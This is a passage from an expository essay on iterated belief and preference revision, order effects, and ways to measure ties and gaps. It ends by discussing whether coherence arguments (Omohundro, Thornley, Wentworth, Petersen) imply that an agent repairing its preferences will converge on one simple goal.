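If the repairs do not commute, the agent can try to make the result independent of their order. One way is to give each comparison a priority and ignore when it arrived.

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that observations should count according to their reliability, and they object to the usual assumption that the newest one overrides the older ones. They imagine someone who comes home to three phone messages from friends about a party he missed. The order of the messages has no bearing on what happened at the party. A historian may even trust older reports of an ancient event more, because their writers lived closer to it.

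If no two observations are equally reliable, the agent can go through them from most to least reliable and accept each one that is consistent with those already accepted. Ordinary iterated revision is the special case in which reliability depends on the date. Most of the postulates for iterated revision, including C1 and independence but not the disputed C2, follow from the principles that Delgrande and colleagues propose for merging, without any appeal to time.

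The same procedure works for comparisons. If the agent with four options holds its preference for d over a least firmly, it accepts the other five comparisons and ends with the ranking a-b-c-d, whatever order it notices the cycles in. If it holds that preference most firmly, followed by a over b and then b over c, it always ends with d-a-b-c.

This requires an order of firmness, like Haret and Wallner's procedure for a single repair, and an agent may hold several comparisons equally firmly. Delgrande and colleagues describe different ways of handling such ties. A cautious agent considers every consistent set of comparisons to which it could add no more, and accepts only what follows from all of them. If it holds all six comparisons in the example equally firmly, there are five such sets, which lead to these rankings:

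- a-b-c-d
- b-c-d-a
- b-d-a-c
- d-a-b-c
- c-d-a-b

They have no comparison in common, so the cautious agent ends up with no preferences. A bolder agent considers only the largest consistent sets. Here there is only one, which has five comparisons and gives the ranking a-b-c-d. With a single three-option cycle, however, three sets tie for largest, and the bolder agent also ends up with no preferences.

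Priorities also require more memory, because the agent has to keep the comparisons it rejects. Suppose it prefers a to b most firmly, then b to c, then c to a. It rejects c over a and gets the ranking a-b-c. Later it comes to prefer b to a more firmly than anything else, so it drops a over b. It can now restore c over a without a conflict, and the ranking becomes b-c-a. If it had discarded c over a, it would have no preference between a and c.

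Finally, a new preference may lose to an older one as soon as it is added. This is reasonable when a passing craving conflicts with a settled principle. But an agent whose tastes have changed needs a way to lower the priority of its old preferences, and the dates of its preferences may be relevant.

### Making the repairs together

An agent can also wait and take in several preferences at once. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) distinguishes this from taking in a single preference with several parts. In the earlier example, the traveller who favoured warm, cheap holidays could keep her preference for cheap ones after turning against the heat, provided "warm" and "cheap" had arrived one after the other. If she takes in the two preferences as a set, she can still keep the one for cheap holidays, and neither has to come first.

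Chandler and Booth, in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, agree that taking in a set and taking in its combined content produce the same beliefs immediately, and that the difference appears only at later revisions. They also support a pair of conditions that Delgrande and Jin proposed. For preferences, these amount to the following:

> If one option has every newly favoured feature that another option has, the change never improves the other option's position relative to it.

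Suppose the diner comes to favour quick dishes and vegetarian dishes at the same time. The curry is both, so it goes to the top. The pasta must stay above the pie, and dal must not fall below the pie. But the pasta is quick and dal is vegetarian, so the conditions do not determine which of them ranks higher. If she had adopted the two preferences one at a time, lexicographic revision would have given priority to the later one, but because she adopts them together, she needs some other basis, such as her old preference for the pasta.

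Combining repairs therefore replaces the question of how to order them with the question of how to group them. If she takes in "quick" and "vegetarian" this week and "cheap" next week, the order of the two weeks can still matter. Waiting longer lets her combine more repairs at once, but in the meantime she has to choose using unrepaired preferences.

New preferences can also conflict with one another. The usual postulates for parallel revision require a consistent result only if the new items are mutually consistent, so an agent that takes in a whole cycle needs another method to repair it. The agent could look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is a-b-c-d in the example with four options. This search, like Alechina and colleagues' problem of making many withdrawals with the least loss, can require a very large amount of computation when there are many options.

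### Keeping the history

A third approach is to keep a record of every input and work out the current ranking from the whole record. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (Liberatore, 2021) gives the example of a hunter who hears from a friend that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and from a postman that there is something red there. He throws stones, nothing moves, and he concludes that both men were joking. Then he hears feathers. He can believe both reports again because he remembers them. If he had erased them, he would have no reason to think that the bird is red.

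Liberatore shows how to calculate the outcome of a long record in which the agent used different kinds of revision. The method covers ten operations, including natural, restrained and lexicographic revision. It can express all of them as lexicographic revisions, although this may require restructuring the record. The agent does not have to write down a complete ranking, which could be far longer than the record.

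A record lets the agent detect order effects, but does not remove them by itself, because lexicographic revisions still give priority to the latest input. The agent can replay the same repairs in another order and compare the endpoints, or go back and apply a rule that ignores when each input arrived. In the example, an agent that had reached b-d-a-c could check its six original comparisons and find that a-b-c-d fits them better.

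As its record of revisions grows, the agent will want to know which entries it can safely delete. For two lexicographic revisions that start from a complete tie, Liberatore (2024) finds that the older one is redundant in exactly four cases: when its favoured set is empty, contains every option, is the same as the newer favoured set, or contains exactly the options the newer one leaves out. Someone who once favoured sweet dishes and now favours all the others can forget the earlier preference, because the new one already separates the two groups. An entry that is redundant in this way stays redundant whatever revisions follow.

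With longer records, deciding whether the oldest revision is redundant is coNP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This holds even for two revisions if a logical formula describes each favoured set, because the agent must then work out which options satisfy the formulas.

Sometimes we have the record but not the original ranking. *Revision by History* (Liberatore 2015) describes a student who has to automate updates that a team has always made by hand. The team cannot explain how it ranks the possibilities, but its logs show every new item and what the team concluded from it. Liberatore gives conditions under which some starting ranking and a given revision rule could have produced such a log, and shows how to construct that ranking. A starting preference ranking could similarly be reconstructed from a record of someone's changes of mind and subsequent choices. But more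 than one ranking may fit the record, and testing a different order of repairs from the wrong starting ranking would prove little.

### Whether order effects are a fault

Philosophers have argued about order effects in Richard Jeffrey's rule for changing degrees of belief. He proposed it for experiences that make a person more or less confident without making her certain. If a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight changes how likely she thinks it is to be green, she adopts the new probability and adjusts her other beliefs to match.

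Suppose she begins at 50%, one glimpse takes her to 70%, and another takes her to 40%. If we swap the two numbers, she ends at 70% instead. In *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978), Hartry Field treated this dependence on order as a problem and proposed to describe each experience by its own strength, separately from the belief it produces. We can measure this strength by how much the experience multiplies the odds:

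- The glimpse that takes her from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 7/3.
- The glimpse that takes her from 70% to 40% multiplies them by 2/7.

The product is 2/3 in either order, which corresponds to 40%.

Daniel Garber replied in 1980 that Field's method gives too much weight to repetition. If an observer looks at the same cloth five times in the same dim light, and each look multiplies the odds by 7/3, her confidence rises from 50% to almost 99%, even though she learns almost nothing after the first look. Methods that add up repeated wishes have the same problem, as reinforcement revision did with the diner who wanted a vegetarian meal three days running.

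In *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective by Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000), Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule by arguing that swapping the numbers does not swap the experiences. A glimpse that takes someone from 70% to 40% would, at the same strength, take her from 50% to about 22%. Someone who goes from 50% to 40% has therefore had a different experience, so we should not expect the two histories to end in the same place. The best reply is that if the same experience can produce different numbers, the hardest part is working out which number it should produce, and Jeffrey's rule gives no account of that.

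Lange's defence can apply to preferences that arrive from outside. A wish for a dog may mean something different to a person who already wants a cat, so the same wishes arriving in a different order may not come with the same reasons. The defence does not help the agent with four options, which has all six comparisons from the beginning and receives nothing new. Whether that agent ends with a-b-c-d or d-a-b-c depends only on the order in which it notices the conflicts and which of the allowed repairs it chooses.

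Delgrande and colleagues make a similar distinction between an unchanging world, where the order of reports should not matter, and a changing one, where it reasonably can. A change of taste resembles the changing world. Repairing a fixed set of preferences resembles the unchanging one, so order effects are a fault there if the agent regards its final preferences as what its original ones supported. Order effects also make the agent easy to influence, because someone who wants it to choose d only has to point out the right cycles and suggest the right allowed reversals.

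It is harder to say what the agent should have done instead, because there may be no correct ranking for it to find. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises this problem for the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value, such as one with better information and more time to reflect. The many ways to idealize a person may lead to different values. She could ask her idealized self which way is best, but she would first have to decide which idealized self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves cannot settle the matter for her unless she chooses to give them that authority.

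The best reply is that she can rely on whatever all reasonable routes share and leave the rest open. This works well if the routes mostly agree, but for the agent with four options it preserves only the preference for b over c. Even that depends on using the win-count rule, since one of the five rankings the cautious agent considered, c-d-a-b, puts c above b. The agent must therefore decide which routes count as reasonable before it can find out what they share, and its existing preferences may not determine which ones do.

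## Measuring what repeated repair does to ties, gaps and competing values

Two agents can both finish their repairs without a cycle and still have very different preferences. One may keep several ties and gaps, while the other has a strict ranking in which a single value decides every choice. To compare them, we need to separate four properties that preferences can have:

- consistent: they contain no cycles
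- complete: they contain no gaps
- simple: they have a short description
- ruled by one value: whenever two options differ on that value, the agent prefers the one that does better on it

Removing cycles guarantees only consistency. If an agent's preferences end up with any of the other three properties, they either had it from the start or got it from the particular rule the agent used.

### Weighing three values

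Suppose someone is choosing among jobs that may or may not be well paid, near home, and interesting, which makes eight kinds of job. She could score them by giving 4 points for pay, 3 for being near home and 2 for interest, or she could give 4, 2 and 1.

| Job | Points with 4, 3, 2 | Points with 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| well paid, near, interesting | 9 | 7 |
| well paid, near | 7 | 6 |
| well paid, interesting | 6 | 5 |
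| near, interesting | 5 | 3 |
| well paid only | 4 | 4 |
| near only | 3 | 2 |
| interesting only | 2 | 1 |
| none of these | 0 | 0 |

Each score is defined by three weights and gives a complete strict ranking. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, pay is the ruling value, because its 4 points outweigh the other two values combined. With 4, 3 and 2, a job that is near and interesting beats one that is only well paid. The two rankings disagree only on that pair out of 28, so a ranking without a ruling value can be almost identical to one with a ruling value.

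A short description does not show that a ranking reflects a single value either. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) shows that n yes-or-no criteria in order of priority can produce 2ⁿ levels. Ten lexicographic revisions can therefore describe a strict ranking of 1,024 options. Each natural revision adds at most one level, so the same ranking takes at least 1,023 natural revisions. The length of a description thus depends on the language used to write it. A ranking based on one value may also have no short description. For example, a drinker who cares only about taste may rank 1,024 wines in an order whose shortest description is the full list.

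Giving one value priority over another does not guarantee consistency, because the combined preferences can still contain a cycle, as in Chomicki's example of a conflict that comes back.

### A measure for each kind of plurality

We can measure ties by counting the pairs of options that the agent considers equally good. A level of k equally good options contains k(k − 1)/2 ties, so a level of four contains six.

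We can measure gaps by counting the strict rankings that agree with all of the agent's preferences, after treating tied options as one. This is more informative than counting the gaps themselves, because gaps can constrain one another. Suppose an agent prefers both a and b to both c and d, but has not compared a with b or c with d. It has two gaps and four compatible rankings. If it instead prefers a to b, b to c, and a to d, but has not compared d with b or c, it still has two gaps but only three compatible rankings, because d can go directly after a, b or c.

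For values, we can count those that still affect a choice, meaning that ignoring the value would change at least one of the agent's preferences. In the job example, all three values count under both scores, since even the weakest one decides between jobs that are otherwise alike. This count therefore can't detect a ruling value. For that, we also need to count the pairs in which the agent overrules each value by preferring the option that does worse on it. The jobs differ on each value in 16 of the 28 pairs.

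| Value | Pairs overruled with 4, 3, 2 | Pairs overruled with 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| pay | 1 | 0 |
| near home | 3 | 4 |
| interest | 5 | 6 |

These counts are informative only if the values sometimes conflict. Chomicki proves that when two numerical scores never disagree about a pair, every weighted sum of them with positive weights gives the same ranking, and so does giving either one priority. If all the well-paid jobs on offer were also the interesting ones, we could not tell from the person's choices whether pay took priority. Chomicki also notes that if two values can each take any real number, no numerical score, including a weighted sum, can represent a strict priority of one over the other.

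### What each revision rule can and cannot reach

In his work on mixed revisions, Liberatore relates a wide range of revision rules to three basic operations: moving, splitting and merging the levels of a ranking. Only merging can make two ranked options equal.

In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) examines what each rule can achieve over a sequence of revisions. Postulates such as C1 constrain each step but do not show which rankings a rule can eventually reach. Liberatore defines nine abilities, which translate to preferences as follows.

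| Ability | What some sequence of revisions can do |
|---|---|
| learnable | turn a complete tie into any ranking |
| correcting | reverse the order of any two options |
| damascan | turn any ranking upside down |
| equating | make any two options equally good |
| believer | make any chosen set the whole top level |
| dogmatic | put any chosen set on top, with everything else tied below |
| amnesic | turn any ranking into a complete tie |
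| plastic | turn any ranking into any other, except a complete tie |
| fully plastic | turn any ranking into any other |

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision are learnable, correcting and damascan, but have none of the other abilities. The proof that they are learnable builds the target ranking from the bottom up. Suppose a diner is indifferent among four dishes, and the target is curry first, pasta second, and dal and pie tied for last. She first comes to favour dal and pie, then pasta, then curry. Each time, the favoured dishes are on one level and move to the top together. The three rules give the same result in that case, so one proof covers them all. An agent can reverse a ranking by favouring each level in turn, starting with the best.

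None of the three rules is equating, because they move and split levels but never merge them. Every level after a revision therefore lies inside a single level from before it, so two options that share a level after a revision must have shared one before it. It follows that no sequence of revisions can put two options on the same level if they started on different ones.

These rules can therefore break ties but can't create them. An agent that begins with a complete tie can reach all 75 rankings of four options. If she ranks pasta first and curry second, with pie and dal tied for last, she can still reach 30 of them. Once that tie breaks, she can reach only the 24 strict rankings.

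### Rules that merge levels

The other seven rules Liberatore studies can merge levels. The last column of the table applies each one to a diner who ranks pasta (a) first, curry (b) second, and pie (c) and dal (d) tied for last. The diner then comes to favour the vegetarian dishes, b and d.

| Rule | What it does | Her new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | moves the best favoured options to the top and merges all others that were level with them or higher | b, then a, then c and d tied |
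| Moderate severe | does the same merging, but moves all favoured options to the top in their old order | b, d, a, c |
| Deep severe | moves all favoured options to the top and merges all others that were level with the worst of them or higher | b, d, then a and c tied |
| Very radical | moves all favoured options to the top and merges all others | b, d, then a and c tied |
| Plain severe | like severe, but the merging extends one level further down | b, then a, c and d tied |
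| Full meet | moves the best favoured options to the top and merges everything else | b, then a, c and d tied |
| Radical | like very radical, but options on the bottom level stay there even if favoured | b, then a, c and d tied |

All ten rules are correcting. They differ in the other abilities, given at least four options.

| Rules | Learnable | Damascan | Equating | Dogmatic | Amnesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
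| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Severe, moderate severe, deep severe, very radical | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Plain severe, full meet | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Radical | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The four rules in the second row are also plastic, and every dogmatic rule is a believer. (Theorem 23 of the paper calls full meet revision amnesic, but its proof is about equating. By definition, full meet revision leaves two levels unless the ranking was already a complete tie.)

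None of the ten rules is fully plastic. Liberatore shows that no rule can be amnesic if it meets two ordinary conditions: every option on the top level after a revision is one the revision favoured, and a revision that favours every option changes nothing. Suppose a revision produced a complete tie. Every option would then be on the top level, so the revision must have favoured all of them. Such a revision changes nothing, so the ranking was already a complete tie. Radical revision avoids this result by breaking the first condition. If an agent comes to favour one of its bottom options, the rule makes all the options equal instead of putting that option first.

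The dogmatic ability is the closest of the nine to having a single goal. An agent with this ability can end up favouring one set of things and considering everything else equally bad. Under plain severe, full meet and radical revision, an agent that starts with a complete tie never has more than two levels, so every sequence of repairs leaves it with either this kind of division or a complete tie.

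The plastic rules can restore lost ties, sometimes while changing little else in the ranking. Suppose an agent ranks a, b, c, d from best to worst and uses severe revision. If it comes to favour c, its ranking becomes c, then a and b tied, then d. If it then favours a and b, its ranking becomes a and b tied, then c, then d. Only the comparison between a and b has changed from the original ranking. But the agent had to favour c for a while to get there, and it may have had no reason to.

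Abilities describe what some sequence of revisions can do, so they do not predict what an ordinary sequence will do. In Liberatore's general proof for severe revision, the sequence first erases almost all of the old ranking and then builds the new one level by level, even if the two differ very little. He suggests that this may be more than a mathematical trick, since old beliefs could be harder to change gradually than to clear away. The negative results are more useful for predicting how an agent will change, because if a rule cannot restore a tie, no sequence of repairs using it will do so.

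### Filling gaps and opening them

The ten rules all work on complete rankings, which have no gaps. For an agent that starts with gaps, the simplest process is to add one comparison at a time, along with whatever follows by transitivity. Chomicki and Song call this the least transitive refinement, because no smaller transitive set contains both the old and the new preferences. Even so, four options can go from no comparisons to a strict ranking in three steps.

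| Comparison added | Gaps left | Compatible strict rankings | Options that nothing beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 24 | a, b, c, d |
| a over b | 5 | 12 | a, c, d |
| b over c | 3 | 4 | a, d |
| c over d | 0 | 1 | a |

The agent added three comparisons, and transitivity filled the other three of the six gaps. In a less efficient order, such as a over b, a over c, a over d, b over c, b over d, and c over d, the agent would need six steps, and the number of compatible rankings would fall from 24 to 12, 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Chomicki shows that when an agent only adds comparisons, an option that drops out of the last column never returns. The agent can then ignore that option, which makes each new choice quicker but an early mistake permanent.

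Revision by a feature can close gaps faster. *Revising Partially Ordered Beliefs*, by Benferhat, Lagrue and Papini, extends lexicographic revision to rankings with gaps. If a diner has not compared any of her four dishes and starts to favour the vegetarian ones, curry and dal, the number of compatible rankings falls from 24 to 4. If she then favours the quick ones, pasta and curry, only one ranking is compatible: curry, pasta, dal, pie.

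Under this rule, a gap closes as soon as a revision favours one of the two options and not the other, and it never reopens. Benferhat and his co-authors prove that there is always a sequence of revisions that leads to a complete ranking. They call this convergence, but not every sequence produces a complete ranking. For example, if the diner's revisions only favour vegetarian dishes, she will never compare curry with dal, because both are vegetarian.

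They also extend a rule from possibility theory that makes all disfavoured options equal. When a revision favours a single option, this rule closes every gap at once by putting that option on top and tying all the others. The preferences are then complete but contain very little information.

Their case for keeping some gaps concerns a farmer with three rules about growing tobacco:

- If the soil and climate are suitable, tobacco is feasible.
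- If they are suitable but there is mildew, it is not feasible.
- If the plot is within the legal size, it is feasible.

The mildew rule is more specific than the soil rule, so it takes priority, but nothing determines how the legal rule compares with either. If all three conditions hold, tobacco is feasible if the legal rule is put first and not feasible if it is put last. Filling the gap would settle whether tobacco is feasible without giving the farmer any reason for the answer.

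Filling gaps does not by itself create a ruling value. Suppose the job seeker prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Her preferences then have nine gaps and are compatible with 48 strict rankings. Pay, nearness and interest each rule in a different four of these, so the other 36 have no ruling value. With four yes-or-no values, only 9,216 of the 1,680,384 compatible rankings have one, or about one in 180. If a gap-filling process regularly ended with a ruling value, the cause would therefore be how the agent chose to fill each gap.

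Deleting comparisons has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent ranks a, b, c, d and uses Alechina and colleagues' algorithm to withdraw its preference for a over d. It also loses b over d and c over d, so the number of compatible rankings rises from 1 to 4. Then withdrawing a over c raises the number to 12, and withdrawing a over b raises it to 24. However, these gaps do not show that the agent has competing values to weigh, because an agent that has deleted all its preferences may have the same gaps as one that is torn between equally strong values.

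### How older values lose influence

When an agent repeatedly uses lexicographic revision, its latest repair becomes the first criterion, the repair before that becomes the second, and so on. Suppose the job seeker begins with all eight jobs tied, then comes to favour interesting jobs, then those near home, then well-paid ones. She ends with the 4, 2, 1 ranking. Pay decides 16 of the 28 pairs, nearness 8 and interest 4. Each value decides half as many pairs as the one adopted after it. With ten yes-or-no values and all 1,024 combinations on offer, the oldest value decides one pair in 1,023.

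An old value may eventually stop affecting the result. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) defines a revision as redundant if removing it from the sequence leads to the same final state. For lexicographic revisions that start from a complete tie, Liberatore proves that the oldest revision is redundant exactly when, for each pair of options it separates, at least one newer revision also separates them. Different newer revisions may do this for different pairs.

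It follows that at most n − 1 past revisions are needed to produce the current ranking of n options. When the revisions are read from newest to oldest, each one that matters must split at least one level, and n options can occupy at most n levels. An agent choosing among four options can therefore forget all but three of its past repairs and still have the same ranking.

Lexicographic revision makes the newest criterion dominant, but that criterion can be a compromise between values. If the job seeker has the 4, 2, 1 ranking and then comes to favour jobs with at least two of the three good features, the rule gives her the 4, 3, 2 ranking, in which no value outweighs the other two combined. To predict whether repeated repair will lead to a single aim, we therefore need to know both the agent's rule and the kinds of inputs it receives.

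### Which rules let one value dominate

The rules can produce very different results from the same inputs. Suppose the job seeker starts with all eight jobs tied, then comes to favour well-paid jobs, then jobs near home, then interesting ones. Reinforcement revision gives each input a strength, and we set these to 4, 3 and 2.

| Rule | Levels | Ties | Values she never overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
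| Natural, severe | 4 | 7 | pay |
| Restrained | 8 | 0 | pay |
| Lexicographic, moderate severe | 8 | 0 | interest |
| Deep severe, very radical | 4 | 7 | interest |
| Plain severe, full meet, radical | 2 | 21 | all three |
| Reinforcement | 8 | 0 | none |

A single value dominates under seven of the rules. It is the newest value under lexicographic, moderate severe, deep severe and very radical revision. Under natural, severe and restrained revision it is the oldest, because later repairs rank jobs within the well-paid and badly paid groups without changing the order of the two groups.

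The oldest value keeps this position only while the repairs are compatible. If the job seeker then comes to favour badly paid jobs, natural revision moves all four of them to the top because they were tied, and she overrules pay in all 16 pairs of jobs that differ in pay. Restrained revision moves only the badly paid job that is near and interesting, so she overrules pay in four pairs.

Plain severe, full meet and radical revision rank the job with all three good features first and tie the other seven. This treats the values equally but removes the competition between them. The person choosing never overrules any value, but only because she has so few preferences left. If the best job is unavailable, she has no preference between a job with two good features and a job with none.

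Reinforcement revision keeps the values in competition because it works like a weighted sum. As long as some job satisfies every input, each job's number is the total strength of the inputs it fails to satisfy. The rule can also restore ties. If she favours interesting jobs once more, with strength 1, interest and nearness both total 3, and a job that is only interesting becomes as good as one that is only near home. If she instead favoured interesting jobs three more times, with strength 2 each time, interest would total 8 against 7 for the other two values together, and every interesting job would rank above every job that isn't interesting. The rule therefore prevents one value from dominating only while no value's total exceeds that of all the others combined.

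None of the rules in the table can create a gap, because each returns a complete ranking. Withdrawals can create gaps, and so can Meng and colleagues' rule for belief algebras.

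## Whether repeated repair drives an agent toward one simple goal

Most writing on where repeated self-repair leads comes from AI safety research. An AI system with many aims, such as honesty, helpfulness and curiosity, has some protection against extreme behaviour, because an extreme act that serves one aim usually conflicts with others. Some researchers expect capable systems to lose this protection as their preferences become more coherent.

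Arguments that repeated repair drives an agent toward one simple goal reach different conclusions. An argument may show that the agent will fill gaps in its preferences, that its values will become simpler to describe, or that one value will override the rest. One of these can happen without the others, so each argument needs its own test.

### From exploitation to expected utility

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued from the money pump that an agent others can exploit loses resources, so it has a reason to change whatever makes it exploitable. He claimed that an agent with no such weakness must maximise expected utility. That means it acts as if it gave each outcome a number, weighted the numbers by probability, and chose the action with the highest total. In the LessWrong post *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer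 Yudkowsky defends a looser version, in which an agent that avoids defeating its own purposes in a particular way must have a matching kind of consistency.

The implied repair rule is to find and change the comparisons that leave the agent worse off. This gives the agent a reason to break every preference cycle it finds, but it secures only consistency. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook preferences without cycles for a full ranking. An agent can avoid cycles without ranking all its options, for example by having no preferences at all.

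According to Thornley, none of the theorems usually cited supplies the missing step. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on gambles, but it isn't about exploitation. Another, the Complete Class Theorem, concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but those for the other three assume completeness. The case therefore depends on whether gaps in an agent's preferences leave it worse off.

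Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that incoherence creates a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it. This pressure also exists only if incoherence leaves the agent worse off in some way, so the same question arises.

### A gap and two trades

The tenant who could not choose between a flat near her work (A) and one near her sister (B) can show how a gap in preferences costs money. A third option, A-minus, is identical to A but costs ten euros more a month. She prefers A to A-minus and cannot rank B against either.

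Suppose the tenant lives in A. A letting agency offers to move her to B and, if she accepts, then offers to move her to A-minus. Her preferences permit both moves, but if she makes both, she pays ten euros more for the same kind of flat. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a trade sequence of this form in 1997. Unlike the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, the tenant can refuse either offer without going against any preference.

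| What she does | Comparisons she adds | Where she can end up | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely wherever she has a gap | none | A, B or A-minus | 2 |
| Comes to prefer B to A | B over A, B over A-minus | B | 0 |
| Comes to prefer A to B | A over B | A | 1 |
| Comes to prefer B to A-minus | B over A-minus | A or B | 1 |
| Moves only to a flat she prefers | none | A | 2 |
| Refuses any flat worse than one she has turned down | none | A or B | 2 |

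Filling a gap prevents the loss in all three cases, but so do the last two policies, which leave her preferences alone.

Adding only "B over A-minus" is the mildest of the gap-filling repairs, because she can still choose either A or B. Repeating it would still change her preferences a great deal. If she made the same repair for every small increase in either rent, any discount on one would make her prefer it, and her gap would have become a tie. She would then have a price in euros for living near her sister. Her preferences would be closer to complete, but neither location would beat the other at every rent.

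Thornley argues that his policy, the last in the table, never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the policy rules out B because the agent turned down something better, A, and the only option left is C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Since B and C are both worse than A, an agent that looked ahead would have taken A at the start.

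To follow this policy, an agent must remember what it gave up. A tenant who gave up A for B must refuse A-minus, while one who has always lived in B may accept it. An agent that remembers only its current position cannot follow the policy, and may find it easier to fill the gap.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of building exploitation arguments. Thornley's policy does not rule out every such argument, but an agent that follows it can avoid this loss without completing its preferences.

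### A committee with vetoes

The tenant's policy of moving only to a flat she prefers comes from *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019). *Why Subagents?* shows that an agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences behaves like a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any change. The tenant's committee needs only two members, one who ranks the flats A, A-minus, B and one who ranks them B, A, A-minus. They agree only that A is better than A-minus, which is also her only preference.

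The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce them. The job seeker who will not weigh pay, nearness and interest against one another needs three members, one for each value. Wentworth concluded that an agent can avoid exploitation without having one overall goal. His other example was a financial market, which can make different trades at the same prices depending on how wealth is distributed among traders.

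Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee misses gains its members could secure by agreeing in advance. Suppose the tenant's trades are reversed, so that she starts in A-minus and the agency offers her B and then, if she accepts, A. The member that ranks B last vetoes the first move, so she stays in A-minus. Both members would gain by agreeing to allow both moves, because she would end up with the same kind of flat for less.

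Wentworth and Lorell give an example about pizza toppings. John and David both rank sausage first and plain cheese last. In between, John ranks pepperoni highest, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy highest, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Before any offers arrive, John agrees not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni.

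This deal could be bad for David if it leaves them with anchovy less often. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. When the two sign, a random draw decides whether each concession takes effect, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. John's concession should then always take effect, and David's should take effect with probability 2/3.

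| Final topping | Probability without the agreement | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |
| pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |

The only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both of them prefer.

The repair rule here fills gaps by committing in advance, and the conclusion is that preferences become complete in a particular sense. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if some option is unranked against each of two others, one of which is better than the other. They prove that preferences with no cycles and no such trio fit a single utility score, even if some gaps remain. For example, if the draw goes against David's concession, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked against each other, but both rank below sausage and above mushroom, so they can share a score.

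The argument doesn't show that one member's values will override the other's. If both concessions take effect, the pair's joint ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which overrules John on one pair of toppings and David on another. Adding John's and David's scores in the example gives the same ranking. The joint ranking is also no simpler to describe than either of theirs.

Wentworth and Lorell also point out weaknesses in the model. Its members ignore the future whenever they trade but consider it when they sign the agreement, which makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. Two members who expect different offers may not find odds that suit both. An agent would also have less reason to complete its preferences if it disliked binding itself or if the drawbacks of negotiating outweighed the benefits.

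### Keeping the gaps by planning ahead

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument considers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, works out an alternative called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent using it compares whole plans:

1. It discards every plan that is worse than another available plan.
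2. It picks any of the remaining plans.
3. If it reconsiders later, it also discards any plan that was worse than another one earlier.

The tenant in A-minus discards the plan of staying there because it is worse than moving twice to reach A. She moves to B and then either stays or continues to A, which avoids the loss without adding any comparisons to her preferences. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that it ranks below another it could have chosen. With suitable methods of looking ahead, the result also holds when outcomes are uncertain. The agent's preferences do not have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

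An agent might follow this rule and still come to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling: repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may pick. He argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent foresees every choice it might face, because all the plans it may follow were acceptable from the start.

A gap in an agent's preferences can close in practice if the agent gets an offer it didn't expect. Suppose the tenant moves from A to B, expecting no further offers, and the agency then offers her A-minus. Under an extended version of the rule, she must refuse because she could have kept A. She therefore has to choose B over A-minus, although she has no preference between them.

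Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If preferences are transitive and the options fall into classes, so that two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class, then at least as many options stay open to free choice as there are classes. The tenant has two classes, one containing A and A-minus and the other containing only B, so the choice between A and B stays open however many surprises she meets.

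That condition excludes many ordinary cases. John and David can compare mushroom with sausage, and sausage with anchovy, but jointly they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so the toppings do not divide into classes. The job seeker's options don't either, because the job with all three good features is comparable to every other job. Whenever some option is best by every standard and gaps remain among the rest, this limit doesn't apply.

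In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule merely "frontloads" the trammelling. As he understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that picking an option does not show a preference for it, since the agent might pick differently next time. For instance, the tenant may still choose A when offered A, B and a discounted B, which she would never do if A and B were tied.

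Petersen is right that gaps can show up across separate choices. But Wentworth's point matters to anyone affected by the results of a single long plan. In the pizza example, a planner with John's and David's scores would at the outset reject the policy of vetoing, because making both concessions raises each man's expected score, even without the lottery. It could then make the same trades as a committee that had signed the agreement.

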